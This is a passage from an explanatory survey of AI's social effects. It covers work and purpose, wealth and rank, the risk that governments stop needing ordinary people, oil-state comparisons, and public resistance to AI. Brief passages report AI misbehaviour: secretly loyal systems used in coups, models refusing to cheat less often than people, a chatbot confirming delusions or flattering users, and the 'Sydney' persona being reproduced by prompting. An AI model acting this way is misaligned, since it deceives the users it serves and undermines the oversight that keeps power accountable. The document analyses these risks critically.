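A fee can deter bad work more than good if the institution refunds it to successful applicants. With a $100 fee, an author with an 80 percent chance of acceptance would pay $20 on average, while one with a 10 percent chance would pay $90. In a simple version of Achim's model, with two types of researcher, a fee that depends on a paper's ambition can solve the editor's problem completely when research is cheap enough to produce. But a doctoral student without a grant still has to find the $100 up front. In court, a fee could keep out the people AI had helped. A waiver for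 people on low incomes would protect them but weaken the deterrent.

AI can also screen what AI has helped to write. In both models of journals, good screening saves reviewers' time, so this could help. It works best where there is a definite standard to check against. A computer can verify a mathematical proof line by line, for example, though Bichler and Gopal stress that correct but trivial papers will pass such checks.

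Even finding errors can be difficult. In one account of a journal founded by AI agents, referees who saw only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts but also 10 of the 16 corrected versions. Screening could also penalise the people who gained most from AI. Achim cites research which found that, among papers written with AI's help, those with more sophisticated writing were less likely to be published, whereas the opposite was true of other papers. Treating fluent prose as a warning sign would catch some junk, but also work by honest authors who had used AI to correct their English.

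Bichler and Gopal would rather have reviewers judge a paper's contribution separately from its presentation. This seems the gentlest remedy because it excludes nobody in particular. But good researchers often write clearly, so reviewers who ignore presentation lose some information.

Employers could rely instead on personal recommendations, which favour the well-connected, or on reputation, which disadvantages newcomers. Reputation may also be a poor guide to ability. On Freelancer.com, a worker's reputation and other visible features explained only about 3 percent of the differences in ability that Galdin and Silbert estimated.

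Live tests are harder to fake than written work. According to Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour, some employers now give more weight to interviews and work trials, some teachers have replaced essays with oral examinations, and at least one newsroom accepts pitches only by phone. These methods suit confident talkers but are harder for people who stammer, are deaf or get nervous in front of an examiner, and an unpaid work trial is hard for anyone with another job or small children. They also take the examiner far more time than reading does. Examining 90 students for 20 minutes each takes a teacher 30 hours.

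Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour also think institutions will mostly fix the problems that the people in charge notice. A teacher can use an oral exam to find out what a student knows, which solves the teacher's immediate problem, but the student gets no practice in building an argument over several pages and noticing where it fails. Hospitals may make the same mistake with software that writes doctors' notes. The hospital gets a good record and the doctor saves time, but a trainee who never writes the note skips the step where she would have had to decide what was wrong with the patient.

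## What would happen to purpose and rank if work mattered less?

If machines did most of the work and every household still had a comfortable income, people would lose whatever their jobs had given them besides money, and a good career would no longer be a way to rise in society. Experiments suggest that some people would miss work even if they kept the money. The claim that social ranks would become more fixed is mostly theory, because most people of working age still live mainly on wages.

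### What a job gives besides pay

The classic study of life without work comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village where most residents lost their jobs when the textile factory they depended on closed during the Great Depression. In their 1933 study, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel found that residents had far more free time but did less with it. Library loans fell by about half in two years, even though borrowing had become free. When the researchers timed people walking on the main street, the men were slower than the women, who still had households to run.

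Jahoda later turned these observations into a theory. The manifest function of a job is to earn money, which is the reason most people give for having one. Jahoda also listed five latent functions, which are the things a job provides besides pay. It divides up the day, the week and the year, brings regular contact with people outside the family, lets a person contribute to something larger than her own goals, gives her a recognised place in society, and requires her to be active.

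A choir provides most of these things too, but its members can skip a rehearsal when they feel low, whereas the need for pay gets people to work even when they feel that way. *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health*, a meta-analysis of research on Jahoda's theory, explains that this pressure might matter because people grow up with timetables that nurseries and schools set for them, and many never learn to structure their own time. Jahoda wrote that the unemployed "do not enjoy" their leisure, according to *Heterogeneities in the latent functions of employment*.

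Marienthal can't show how much of this harm came from losing work, because the villagers also lost their wages. Hunger, for example, may explain why men walked slowly.

### Work or the same money

Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, separated the effects of work from those of pay in refugee camps in Bangladesh. The refugees were Rohingya who had fled Myanmar and had no legal right to work. The researchers randomly divided 745 of them into three groups for two months. The first group had a job that paid 450 taka (about $5.30) a week. They walked around their part of the camp and recorded what their neighbours were doing, for about two and a half hours a day, about three days a week. The second group got the same money for answering a five-minute weekly survey, and the third got 50 taka for the same survey.

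The money was probably enough to double what a refugee in the camp could consume in a week. Yet cash alone raised an index of well-being by only 0.06 points, which could be chance, while the job raised it by 0.21. The job also reduced the severity of depression by 0.24 standard deviations, nearly as much as the difference between refugees who had lost a friend or relative in the violence in Myanmar and those who had not.

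The workers seemed to know that the job did them good. At the end, about 70 percent were willing to work another week without pay. About 55 percent were willing even when they could get $2.50 for answering a short survey instead.

These results only partly fit Jahoda's theory. Social contact did not clearly rise more among the workers than in the cash group, and giving some workers their shift calendar in advance made no difference. The clearest change was in how valuable people felt to their families, mostly among men. Men with the job ranked themselves higher in the family than before, while men with only the cash ranked themselves lower. Women ranked themselves higher in both groups.

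The refugees already spoke to about 14 adults a day, so they may have needed company less than someone who lives alone. The job was also light, part-time and free of harsh bosses. Hussam and colleagues warn against applying their results to other places and kinds of work, and a job in a slaughterhouse might well do less for well-being.

Some evidence from a rich country comes from Marienthal itself. In 2020, Austria's employment service began offering a job to everyone in the municipality who had been out of work for at least nine months. Most of those who joined worked for a new social enterprise that did gardening, carpentry and childcare. Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, randomly chose half of the first 62 participants to start four months before the others, and surveyed both groups between the two start dates.

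The early starters scored 0.68 on a 0-to-1 scale of Jahoda's benefits of work, and those still waiting scored 0.57. But the scale includes financial strain, which improved the most because the programme raised average income from €888 to €1,280 a month. Among the non-financial benefits, the clearest gain was in social recognition. The gains in time structure, contact and shared purpose were small enough to be due to chance, and depression and perceived social status hardly changed.

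Only 43 people answered the relevant questions, so the survey could easily have missed modest effects. People still waiting for a job also knew they would soon have one, which may have cheered them up. The trial shows that a carefully designed job can improve the lives of people who have long been out of work, but unlike the study in Bangladesh, it can't separate the effects of the job from the effects of the money.

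### Money without a job

In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) compared 1,000 low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month for three years with 2,000 who received $50 a month. The larger payment reduced the share of people in the labour market by 3.9 percentage points, and recipients worked one to two hours less a week, using the time mostly for leisure. The researchers could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement.

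Recipients felt better in the first year, but by the second the difference had mostly disappeared. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, which reports on the same trial, found that they were no more politically active either, despite having extra money and slightly more free time.

Three years of unearned money didn't weaken the norm that adults should work. Recipients came to value work more and to think worse of people who don't work, perhaps because those who kept their jobs wanted to show that they weren't living off the payment. For a while, recipients were also more likely to report a disability that limited their work. Vivalt and colleagues suggest that recipients may have seen doctors more often, or that some without jobs may have wanted a respectable reason for not working.

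A German trial had much better results. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 107 people who lived alone received €1,200 a month for three years. Compared with a control group, their life satisfaction rose by 0.43 standard deviations and their sense of purpose by 0.25. Most of the gain in well-being remained 18 months after the payments ended. They also spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends.

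Bohmann and colleagues think the American payment did less good partly because recipients shared it with a household of about three people on average. They also point to Germany's wider health insurance and welfare benefits. It probably also mattered that the German recipients were no less likely to work than the control group, so they had the payment as well as everything a job provides.

Neither trial tested life without work. Most recipients lived among people with jobs. They also knew the payments would stop, so anyone who expected to need a job again in two years had good reason to keep the one they had.

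### Families where factory work vanished

Work also affects who marries and who raises children. *When Work Disappears* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2019) studied parts of the United States where competition from imports destroyed factory jobs between 1990 and 2014. Where the losses fell mainly on men, young adults married less and had fewer children, a larger share of children grew up in poor single-parent households, and more young men died early. Where the losses fell mainly on women, marriage tended to increase.

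Men's earnings relative to women's therefore seem to matter. If AI replaced male and female workers equally, it might affect marriage less than the loss of factory jobs did. Secure incomes would also remove some of the harm, since much of what these families suffered was poverty. The payments in the American cash trial had no clear effect on marriage or divorce, although the first analyses of similar experiments in the 1970s had suggested that payments led more couples to split up.

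A fall in marriage wouldn't always be a loss, because a woman with her own guaranteed income can leave a violent husband more easily. But the men in the Bangladeshi camps felt less valuable to their families when they brought home money they hadn't worked for. A universal payment could have the same effect on men who still see themselves as providers.

### Would people get used to it?

Many people live well without a job. Retired people are often content, and European aristocrats managed without paid work for centuries. Perhaps being out of work hurts mainly because other people expect you to have a job.

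There is good evidence that being expected to work affects how unemployed people feel. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) found that unemployed Germans became much more satisfied with life when they reached retirement. Their days can't have changed much, since they had no job before or after, but nobody expected them to look for work any more. *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (Clark, 2003) found that unemployed people in Britain were less unhappy if many others around them were also unemployed. Much of the shame of unemployment might therefore disappear if nobody worked.

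It might take a long time, though. In Marienthal, most of the village was out of work, and people still became listless. In the Bangladeshi camps, only 11 percent of the sample had worked in the previous month, yet having a job still made men feel more valuable. Both groups were poor and had grown up expecting to work, so neither shows how people would feel if they had never expected to. Retired people are an imperfect guide too, because unlike a 20-year-old, they can look back on a career.

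A change in norms would also help with some of work's latent functions more than others. It could remove the stigma of having no job, but it wouldn't structure people's days or help them meet new people. For that, they would need other reasons to go somewhere regularly.

Other activities could provide status. Computers have played better chess than any human since the 1990s, but people still admire human champions. A society with little work could similarly honour people for music, sport or looking after others. However, most people will never be champions at anything, whereas an ordinary job gives them a place where others rely on them.

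### Why wealth would decide rank

People get income from working or from owning capital, such as shares, land and machines. Labour's share is the part of a country's total income that is paid for work. When that share falls, a family's income depends less on what its members can do and more on what they own.

An invented country has two families. The Lopezes are surgeons who earn 70 percent of all wages but own 10 percent of the capital. The Harts earn the other 30 percent of wages and own 90 percent of the capital.

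| Labour's share of income | The Lopezes' share | The Harts' share |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 52% | 48% |
| 50% | 40% | 60% |
| 10% | 16% | 84% |
| 0% | 10% | 90% |

In the first row, the Lopezes get 70 percent of the 70 percent that goes to labour and 10 percent of the 30 percent that goes to capital, which adds up to 52 percent. They have the higher income as long as labour's share is above two-thirds. If labour's share falls to zero, income is divided between the two families in the same proportions as their wealth, and the Lopezes' work as surgeons no longer adds to their income.

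The Lopezes would not necessarily become poor. If the country's total income grew tenfold while labour's share fell from 70 to 10 percent, they would be about three times as rich as before, but they would fall from first place to a distant second.

Their children would also find it harder to climb back. Today, a clever child from a poor family can train as a surgeon and overtake someone who inherited a modest fortune. Without wages, she could rise only by saving more, investing better, inheriting or marrying well. If both families save the same proportion of their income and earn the same return, the Harts will stay nine times richer. If both reinvest everything but the Harts earn 7 percent a year and the Lopezes 5 percent, the Harts will be nearly 16 times richer after 30 years.

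In the United States, income is much more equal than wealth. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, compare the two with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If labour's share of income fell to zero and all capital earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

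Even a Gini coefficient of 0.75 may be too low. Poorer Americans hold much of their wealth in their homes, and a cheap house adds nothing to the output of an automated economy. Company shares would probably gain more value, and their ownership is much more concentrated, with a Gini coefficient above 0.9.

### How large is labour's share now?

Labour's share of income is still far from zero. According to Trammell and Patel, it has historically been 60 to 80 percent in rich countries, with the rest going to capital. But in the United States, employees' pay and benefits make up only about half of gross domestic income.

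The two figures aren't directly comparable. The American one excludes self-employed people's earnings from their work and is a share of a total that includes sales taxes and the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. The American figure's trend is more informative than its level. Employees received about 58 percent in 1970, and most of the fall since then came before chatbots existed.

Economists have blamed the earlier decline on causes including imports, weaker unions and the growth of a few very profitable companies. AI may now be adding to it, because companies that sell chips and computing power are making enormous profits. But a national total can't show how much of the recent fall AI caused, and wages could recover if the investment boom ended.

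### A society frozen by inheritance

Some writers expect AI to make today's ranks permanent. Trammell and Patel give the most detailed version of this forecast, building on the economist Thomas Piketty. He argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit unless wars or other shocks interrupt it, because the rich save more and get better returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. In their account, when rich people bought more hammers, each hammer became less useful because there weren't enough hands to use them. Returns on capital then fell and wages rose, which kept inequality in check.

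Robots that can do everything would end this correction, because they don't need human workers. The rich could then keep accumulating capital without pushing up wages. They would probably also keep earning higher returns than other investors, since many fast-growing companies are open only to large private investors. In the United States, private firms held 8 percent of corporate capital in 2000 and hold about 19 percent now.

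Trammell and Patel think advanced AI would end "wealth churn", their term for new fortunes replacing old ones. At present, talent is surprisingly hard to buy. The US government gave the scientist Samuel Langley $50,000 to build an aeroplane, but two bicycle makers from Ohio succeeded first. Investors could copy a brilliant AI system as often as they liked, without sharing the profits with a founder. An heir who spent too much could still lose a family's fortune, but the family could never earn it back, so parents would have a strong reason to tie up their wealth in trusts.

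Relations within families would change too. Young people now gradually become independent by earning and saving money. Without wages, they would depend on their parents or the state until they inherited, which could be at 60 or later if people live longer. A parent who disapproved of a daughter's marriage would have much more power over her than most parents have today.

Poor countries could also stop catching up with rich ones. Since about 1950 they have on average grown faster, because they could employ underused workers on imported machines. If machines could run without workers, this advantage would disappear. Natural resources wouldn't make up for it, since they account for only about 5 percent of the world's income.

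### What economists dispute

The forecast depends on machines replacing nearly all human labour. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not easily replaced labour so far, at least in the United States. If some essential work still needed people, that work could become so valuable that labour's share of income would rise. The same could happen if people preferred a human nurse or priest. Recent progress in AI makes it harder to name tasks that only people can do, but a preference for human company doesn't depend on what machines can do.

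In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) disputes the claims that labour's share of income will fall to zero and that a global tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. He argues that the debate mixes up separate questions, such as how easily machines replace workers, how quickly equipment wears out and how much returns on investment differ.

How quickly machines wear out makes a large difference to how much their owners gain. If a data centre earns $100 million a year but its owner must spend $60 million of that replacing old chips, only $40 million is left to spend or save. In an economy full of short-lived machines, capital could therefore receive a very high share of income before replacement costs while its owners got richer fairly slowly.

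Returns might also become more equal. Trammell and Patel accept that AI could make it easier to pool small savings and invest them in companies that are now open only to rich investors. If the Harts and the Lopezes earned the same return, the gap between them would stay wide but stop growing.

The blogger thezvi complains in *Dos Capital* that people who make economic arguments about AI often leave their key assumptions unstated. For instance, the argument that workers will find new jobs because they always have assumes that there will still be something they do better or more cheaply than machines.

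If labour's share of income fell a long way, people's income rank would probably move closer to their wealth rank, because more income would come from capital. A permanent ruling class of heirs is much less certain. It would require the rich to keep earning more, their descendants to keep saving, and governments to do little about it for several generations.

People might not accept such an order peacefully. Even Durkheim's caste societies held together only while the lower ranks accepted their place. Trammell and Patel note that people regard income from inherited capital as less fair than income from work. The rich could no longer claim to have earned their position, and everyone else would know that they could not change their own by working harder.

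### Does access to AI narrow the gaps today?

While people still live on wages, AI could also make ranks less rigid by helping weaker workers catch up. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers whose company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, workers resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour on average. The less skilled and less experienced workers gained the most, while the best hardly improved.

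Help with harder decisions can instead widen the gap between strong and weak performers. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser. Those whose businesses had been doing well improved their results by more than 15 percent, while those who had been struggling did nearly 10 percent worse. The struggling owners seem to have asked about harder problems, and knowing which advice to ignore takes some judgement.

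Better-off workers were also quicker to start using AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *The Unequal Adoption of ChatGPT Exacerbates Existing Inequalities Among Workers*, combined a large Danish survey with official earnings records. ChatGPT users had earned slightly more than others in the same occupation before it appeared, and women used it much less than men. The survey dates from late 2023 and early 2024, and the gap in basic access has probably shrunk as AI has spread widely since then. Differences may remain in who can pay for the best models and who knows how to use them well.

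These studies compare workers within an occupation or owners of similar businesses, so they reveal little about class. To learn whether AI helps poor children rise, researchers would have to follow children from rich and poor families into adulthood. A free AI tutor could greatly help a girl whose parents can't afford a human one. But if it helps her become an excellent accountant and machines then take over accounting, her knowledge won't have raised her rank.

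## Would governments and elites still need ordinary people?

Governments need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve as soldiers, and companies need them as workers and customers. If AI could do nearly all of this work, those in power would have less reason to care how everyone else lives. The history of oil-rich states suggests this worry has some basis, though countries with strong democratic institutions have coped well with oil. No country has ever gone without most of its people's work, so nobody knows how well those institutions would work in that situation.

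The fullest version of the argument is in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the paper behind the research agenda mentioned earlier, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors. It argues that people could lose influence step by step even if nobody planned it and every AI system did exactly what its user asked.

### How people keep institutions on their side

Kulveit and colleagues think people steer the economy more through ordinary earning and spending than through deliberate acts such as strikes and boycotts. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply a stranger with coffee because she can pay for it, and she can pay mainly because somebody needs her work. If AI did her job, she would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what she wants.

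Companies could find it hard to avoid replacing people with AI. A company that required human approval for every decision might lose business to a rival whose AI decides in seconds. Companies can also copy an AI system immediately, while an accountant takes years to train. If young people expect accounting jobs to disappear, fewer will train for them, which gives employers another reason to automate.

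In the milder outcome, people live comfortably on dividends or government payments but have little say in what the economy produces. In the harsher one, AI companies outbid them for land and energy, and some people can't afford necessities even though the economy is growing.

Kulveit and colleagues think culture has also depended on people. A useful recipe spreads because it feeds the people who cook it. A destructive cult can spread too, but it dies out if it ruins all its members. AI could remove this limit by writing, recommending and repeating ideas that no human believes. This danger is separate from homogenization, since a culture could be varied and still harm people. A small early example is "Sydney", an unstable character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, where later models could learn from them. A few lines of prompting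 could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model.

The state needs people's money, their service and their everyday obedience to the law. If it treats them too badly, they may stop paying taxes, or soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. With AI, a government could tax a few rich companies, police the streets with machines and detect protests while people were still planning them. If AI also drafted and interpreted the laws, the laws might become too complicated for citizens to challenge.

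### How one loss could speed the others

Governments regulate companies, and public opinion influences governments. These connections can help correct a system that goes wrong, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that they can also spread harm. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence both the law and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies could similarly use their growing wealth to win looser rules, which would make them even richer.

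Policies that protect people's incomes or culture can also weaken their political power. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can still buy food, but the government no longer needs their taxes, and they risk losing their income if they anger it. Restricting manipulative AI content might protect culture, but it would also give officials more power over what citizens read.

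This reasoning has a gap, because if connections between the economy, state and culture can carry either harm or help, they can also spread a recovery. For example, workers who lose their jobs can elect a government that restrains the companies. To show that losses would snowball, Kulveit and colleagues would have to show that the harmful influences are stronger. They suggest measurements that might help, such as the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI, but report no figures for them.

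### Does being needed protect people?

Being needed protects people only if they can refuse to cooperate. American cotton planters depended on enslaved workers for nearly everything they sold, but the workers had almost no legal rights, and the planters used violence to keep them from refusing.

Rulers sometimes had to listen to people who could refuse them. Charles I of England ruled without Parliament for eleven years but recalled it in 1640 because he needed money for a war with the Scots. *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel, 2020) compared neighbourhoods in the Congolese city of Kananga where the government introduced property tax collection at random with others where it didn't. Although only about 12 percent of owners in the taxed neighbourhoods paid, the share of residents who came to public meetings or submitted an evaluation of the government was about 5 percentage points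 higher there. Taxation led people to ask for more of a say, but this doesn't show that they got it.

The evidence that military service leads to voting rights is more mixed. Britain gave nearly all adult men the vote in 1918, after many men without it had fought in the First World War. But Prussia conscripted men for about a century without giving them equal votes, and New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without requiring them to fight.

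People may well keep some influence even when nobody needs their work, as pensioners do. Most pensioners do little paid work and none serve as soldiers, but rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. However, pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and the police and soldiers who defend the constitution have parents of their own. Votes might protect people less if hardly anyone worked and machines did the policing.

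### The comparison with oil

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a future with AGI to today's rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxes on their citizens' work. Governments that rely on those taxes have a financial reason to build schools, because educated workers pay more tax, while a ruler funded by oil has much less reason to do so. Drago and Laine think governments and companies that earned their money from AI would similarly stop investing in people.

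Taxes on work are currently the largest source of government revenue, according to Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*. They cite a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most a government can raise from these taxes, as a share of national income:

maximum share = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε describes how strongly people's taxable work responds to taxes. If ε is 0.5 and workers receive 60 percent of income (α = 0.4), the government can raise at most about 46 percent of national income by taxing work. If workers receive only 10 percent (α = 0.9), it can raise less than 10 percent this way and has to raise most of its revenue from other sources.

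Living conditions in oil states vary widely. The Intelligence Curse quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. From 1995 to 2014, both countries received slightly more than $8,000 per person in resource income and had long-ruling autocrats. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil wealth when they fear for their power. Oman's sultan faced a rebellion in the south when he took power in 1970.

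The richer Gulf monarchies illustrate another possible future, in which citizens live comfortably but can't vote their rulers out. Irwin and colleagues exaggerate when they write that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Drago and Laine think even citizens' comfort in such a future would be insecure, because AI surveillance and drones could leave rulers with little reason to fear a revolt.

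### Does oil weaken democracy?

The comparison is weaker if oil doesn't harm democracy, and political scientists disagree about whether it does. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) used records going back to 1800 and compared each country with itself over time, so that lasting differences between countries, such as colonial history, wouldn't distort the result. They found no general tendency for oil and other resources to keep dictators in power. NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010) describes similar research, including a study by Romain Wacziarg that found no evidence that high oil prices harm democracy.

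Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that the link between oil and democratization depends on the period. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil production became democracies more than twice as often as those with it. With a higher threshold for what counts as an oil producer, the difference was fivefold.

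Andersen and Ross think this is because foreign companies kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took over their oil fields or negotiated better contracts. This fits Drago and Laine's argument well, since oil began to hold back democracy only once rulers received the income.

The evidence has limits. Six of the eleven countries that Andersen and Ross follow as steady oil producers since 1960 are on the Persian Gulf, so regional politics may explain part of the gap. Their result also concerns dictatorships that fail to become democracies, while many people who worry about AI fear that existing democracies will decay. Drago and Laine cite research in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

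Norway is the best-known example. It had a stable democracy, capable officials and a critical press before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. But oil provides only about 30 percent of government revenue, and most Norwegian adults work. Norway is good evidence that a strong democracy can manage a large oil income, but it doesn't show whether a democracy would survive if the government hardly needed anyone's work.

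AI could also make governments less dependent on their people than oil does. A dictator with oil still needs soldiers and officials, and he has some reason to educate people for when the oil runs out. AI might replace the soldiers and officials, and it wouldn't run out. On the other hand, AI faces a kind of competition that oil fields don't, because companies can invent better systems. If several companies offer similar systems, competition could lower prices and pass much of the benefit on to users, leaving less profit to fund a government.

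### Taking power without many helpers

A small group might also use AI to seize power quickly. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that people seizing power in the past needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could remove that obstacle. In August 1991, for example, hardliners tried to take control of the Soviet Union, but members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

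A plot would be much more likely to stay secret if machines replaced most of the people helping with it. Suppose each helper has a 1 percent chance of exposing the plot, independently of the others. The chance that nobody exposes it is about 0.004 percent with 1,000 helpers, 37 percent with 100, and 90 percent with 10. These figures are only an illustration, because real conspirators choose people they trust.

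Davidson and colleagues describe three dangers. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a system to be loyal to her before the army starts using it. Or a few people could keep a much more capable model to themselves and use it for hacking, strategy and weapons design.

Human conscience is an unreliable safeguard. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but other officers carried out the order. Machines may refuse even less often. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, language models were less likely than people to refuse instructions to cheat. A company can train its models to refuse orders like these, but the people who control the training could undo it.

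A coup of this kind would still be difficult. The plotters would need machines that could take and hold buildings, and a lead over everyone else who had advanced AI. Nobody has staged such a coup, so the argument rests on how capable AI might become and who might control it.

The evidence on repression is better. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied purchases of facial-recognition AI by local governments in China. Governments bought more of it after unrest, and those that bought more had less unrest later. Good weather usually makes protests more likely, but its effect was weaker where the police had bought more of the technology, which suggests that the technology itself helped reduce unrest. Companies that won the contracts later developed more new products, including commercial ones.

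AI can already help a government prevent protests, and demand for repression can help AI companies grow. But the police forces that used AI still relied on human officers, and preventing local protests is easier than stopping a national uprising.

### Does relying on a chatbot cost people power?

Individual users can lose control over their own lives in a different way. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had AI read and rate the conversations. It looked for cases where Claude might give users false beliefs, make moral judgments for them, or take over important personal decisions.

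Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort a user's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion, occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations (about 1 in 1,300). At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases each day. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software.

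Some users asked Claude for romantic messages and seemed to send them word for word. A few people who sent messages drafted by Claude regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Yet in a separate set of rated conversations, users were more likely than average to give a thumbs-up to those with moderate or severe problems. This gives companies a poor incentive, as flattery does.

Such low rates are sensitive to rating errors. The AI's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but that is a loose standard on a scale with only four levels. If the AI wrongly rated 1 conversation in 2,000 as severe, about two-thirds of the 0.076 percent would be false alarms. The true harm could also be larger, because people don't always return to a chatbot to report that its advice went wrong. Anthropic was studying its own product, and two of the four researchers also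 worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, so an independent replication would be useful.

These results have little direct bearing on the larger claim. A nurse might use AI sensibly and still lose influence if hospitals stopped needing nurses. A man who lets a chatbot write his love letters can still vote and go on strike. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably reach them, and adds that people can lose control at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. For example, someone who can't find her way without satellite navigation can still decide where to go.

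People's reliance on AI would matter more if it made them worse at noticing or resisting a wider loss of influence. Someone who asks a chatbot what to think about a new law might never hear the best argument against it. Sharma and colleagues didn't test whether this happens.

### Would people really let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that these scenarios leave out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues, and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who describes how many smaller harms from AI could build up until society collapses. He says feedback only makes things worse in both accounts, although it can also slow a process down. For instance, job losses could cause protests, which could bring new laws that make it harder to replace workers.

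Jedlička thinks the scenarios rely too heavily on technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image, in which people invent a technology that opens a door and then decide whether to walk through it.

He also stresses that people act on what they believe, whether or not it is true. A sound bank can fail if enough customers think it is about to. Similarly, workers who blame AI for layoffs that bad management caused may still organise against AI. Fear of AI could therefore change its development before AI has done much harm.

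Jedlička calls a large enough change of this kind a "social singularity". The name refers to the technological singularity, a predicted point at which AI progress transforms the world beyond recognition. In a social singularity, people expect that point to come and react strongly enough to redirect AI development. A warning about disempowerment could then prove wrong because people acted on it.

The reaction could split society. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on AI companies, and an opposing bloc of people who have lost jobs or independence. He points out that Marx's theory of class conflict helped create the movements that fought over it. Many of the workers AI might replace are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than workers displaced by earlier machines.

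Not every country would follow the same path. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger worker protections than the United States, while the Chinese government tightly controls both companies and public debate. Early decisions can also last a long time. Britain set a standard track width in 1846 to settle a dispute between railway companies, and choices about who may own or modify AI models could be just as hard to reverse.

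Jedlička expects people's feelings about AI to diverge too. Some may become attached to AI companions or carers and defend them. Others may feel controlled by AI and push back, a response psychologists call reactance.

This critique identifies a real weakness, but it is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider protest, regulation and cultural resistance and explain why each might fail. They don't examine in any detail how resistance could change events while people still have power. Jedlička shows that resistance is likely, but not that it would succeed, which is harder to show.

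His historical examples are mixed. In 1811 and 1812, English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines that threatened their livelihoods, and the government sent in soldiers and hanged some of the workers. The Swing Riots of the early 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines, may have achieved more. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that the riots led voters in nearby constituencies to elect more supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. Parliament extended the vote the next year, but most farm workers still couldn't vote.

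Jedlička accepts that disempowerment could happen anyway, and that a failed revolt might strengthen those in power for decades. He doesn't say how likely any of these outcomes is. His alternative could also damage social cohesion, since people might keep their influence only after years of bitter or even violent conflict.

In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) suggests why people might not resist at all. People notice when they lose a job, but if AI gradually changed the culture that shapes their values, they might see nothing wrong with the result. This is possible but very hard to test, because contented people would look the same whether AI had manipulated them or improved their lives. The Elon poll described earlier shows that people are worried at present.

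### Opposition across party lines

Some resistance has already begun. Jedlička's examples include hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI models by corrupting their training data, and strikes in the creative industries. Mihm (2026), in *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet*, describes a "shared hatred" of data centres among Democrats and Republicans in the United States. Data Center Watch, which tracks local campaigns against them, reported in 2025 that opposition had blocked or delayed American projects worth $64 billion.

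Public opposition to data centres is a problem for any scenario in which the public stays passive. Data centres also give people leverage that doesn't depend on their jobs, since a council can refuse a building permit even if none of its voters work. Because the opposition crosses party lines, neither party can easily dismiss it as the other side's cause.

But people who oppose a data centre aren't necessarily against AI. Many object to noise, water use or higher electricity bills, and might be satisfied if the company built somewhere else. Most US adults also use language models. A coalition that agrees on stopping a data centre may also split over who should own AI or how to share the profits.

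### A quarrel over the machines themselves

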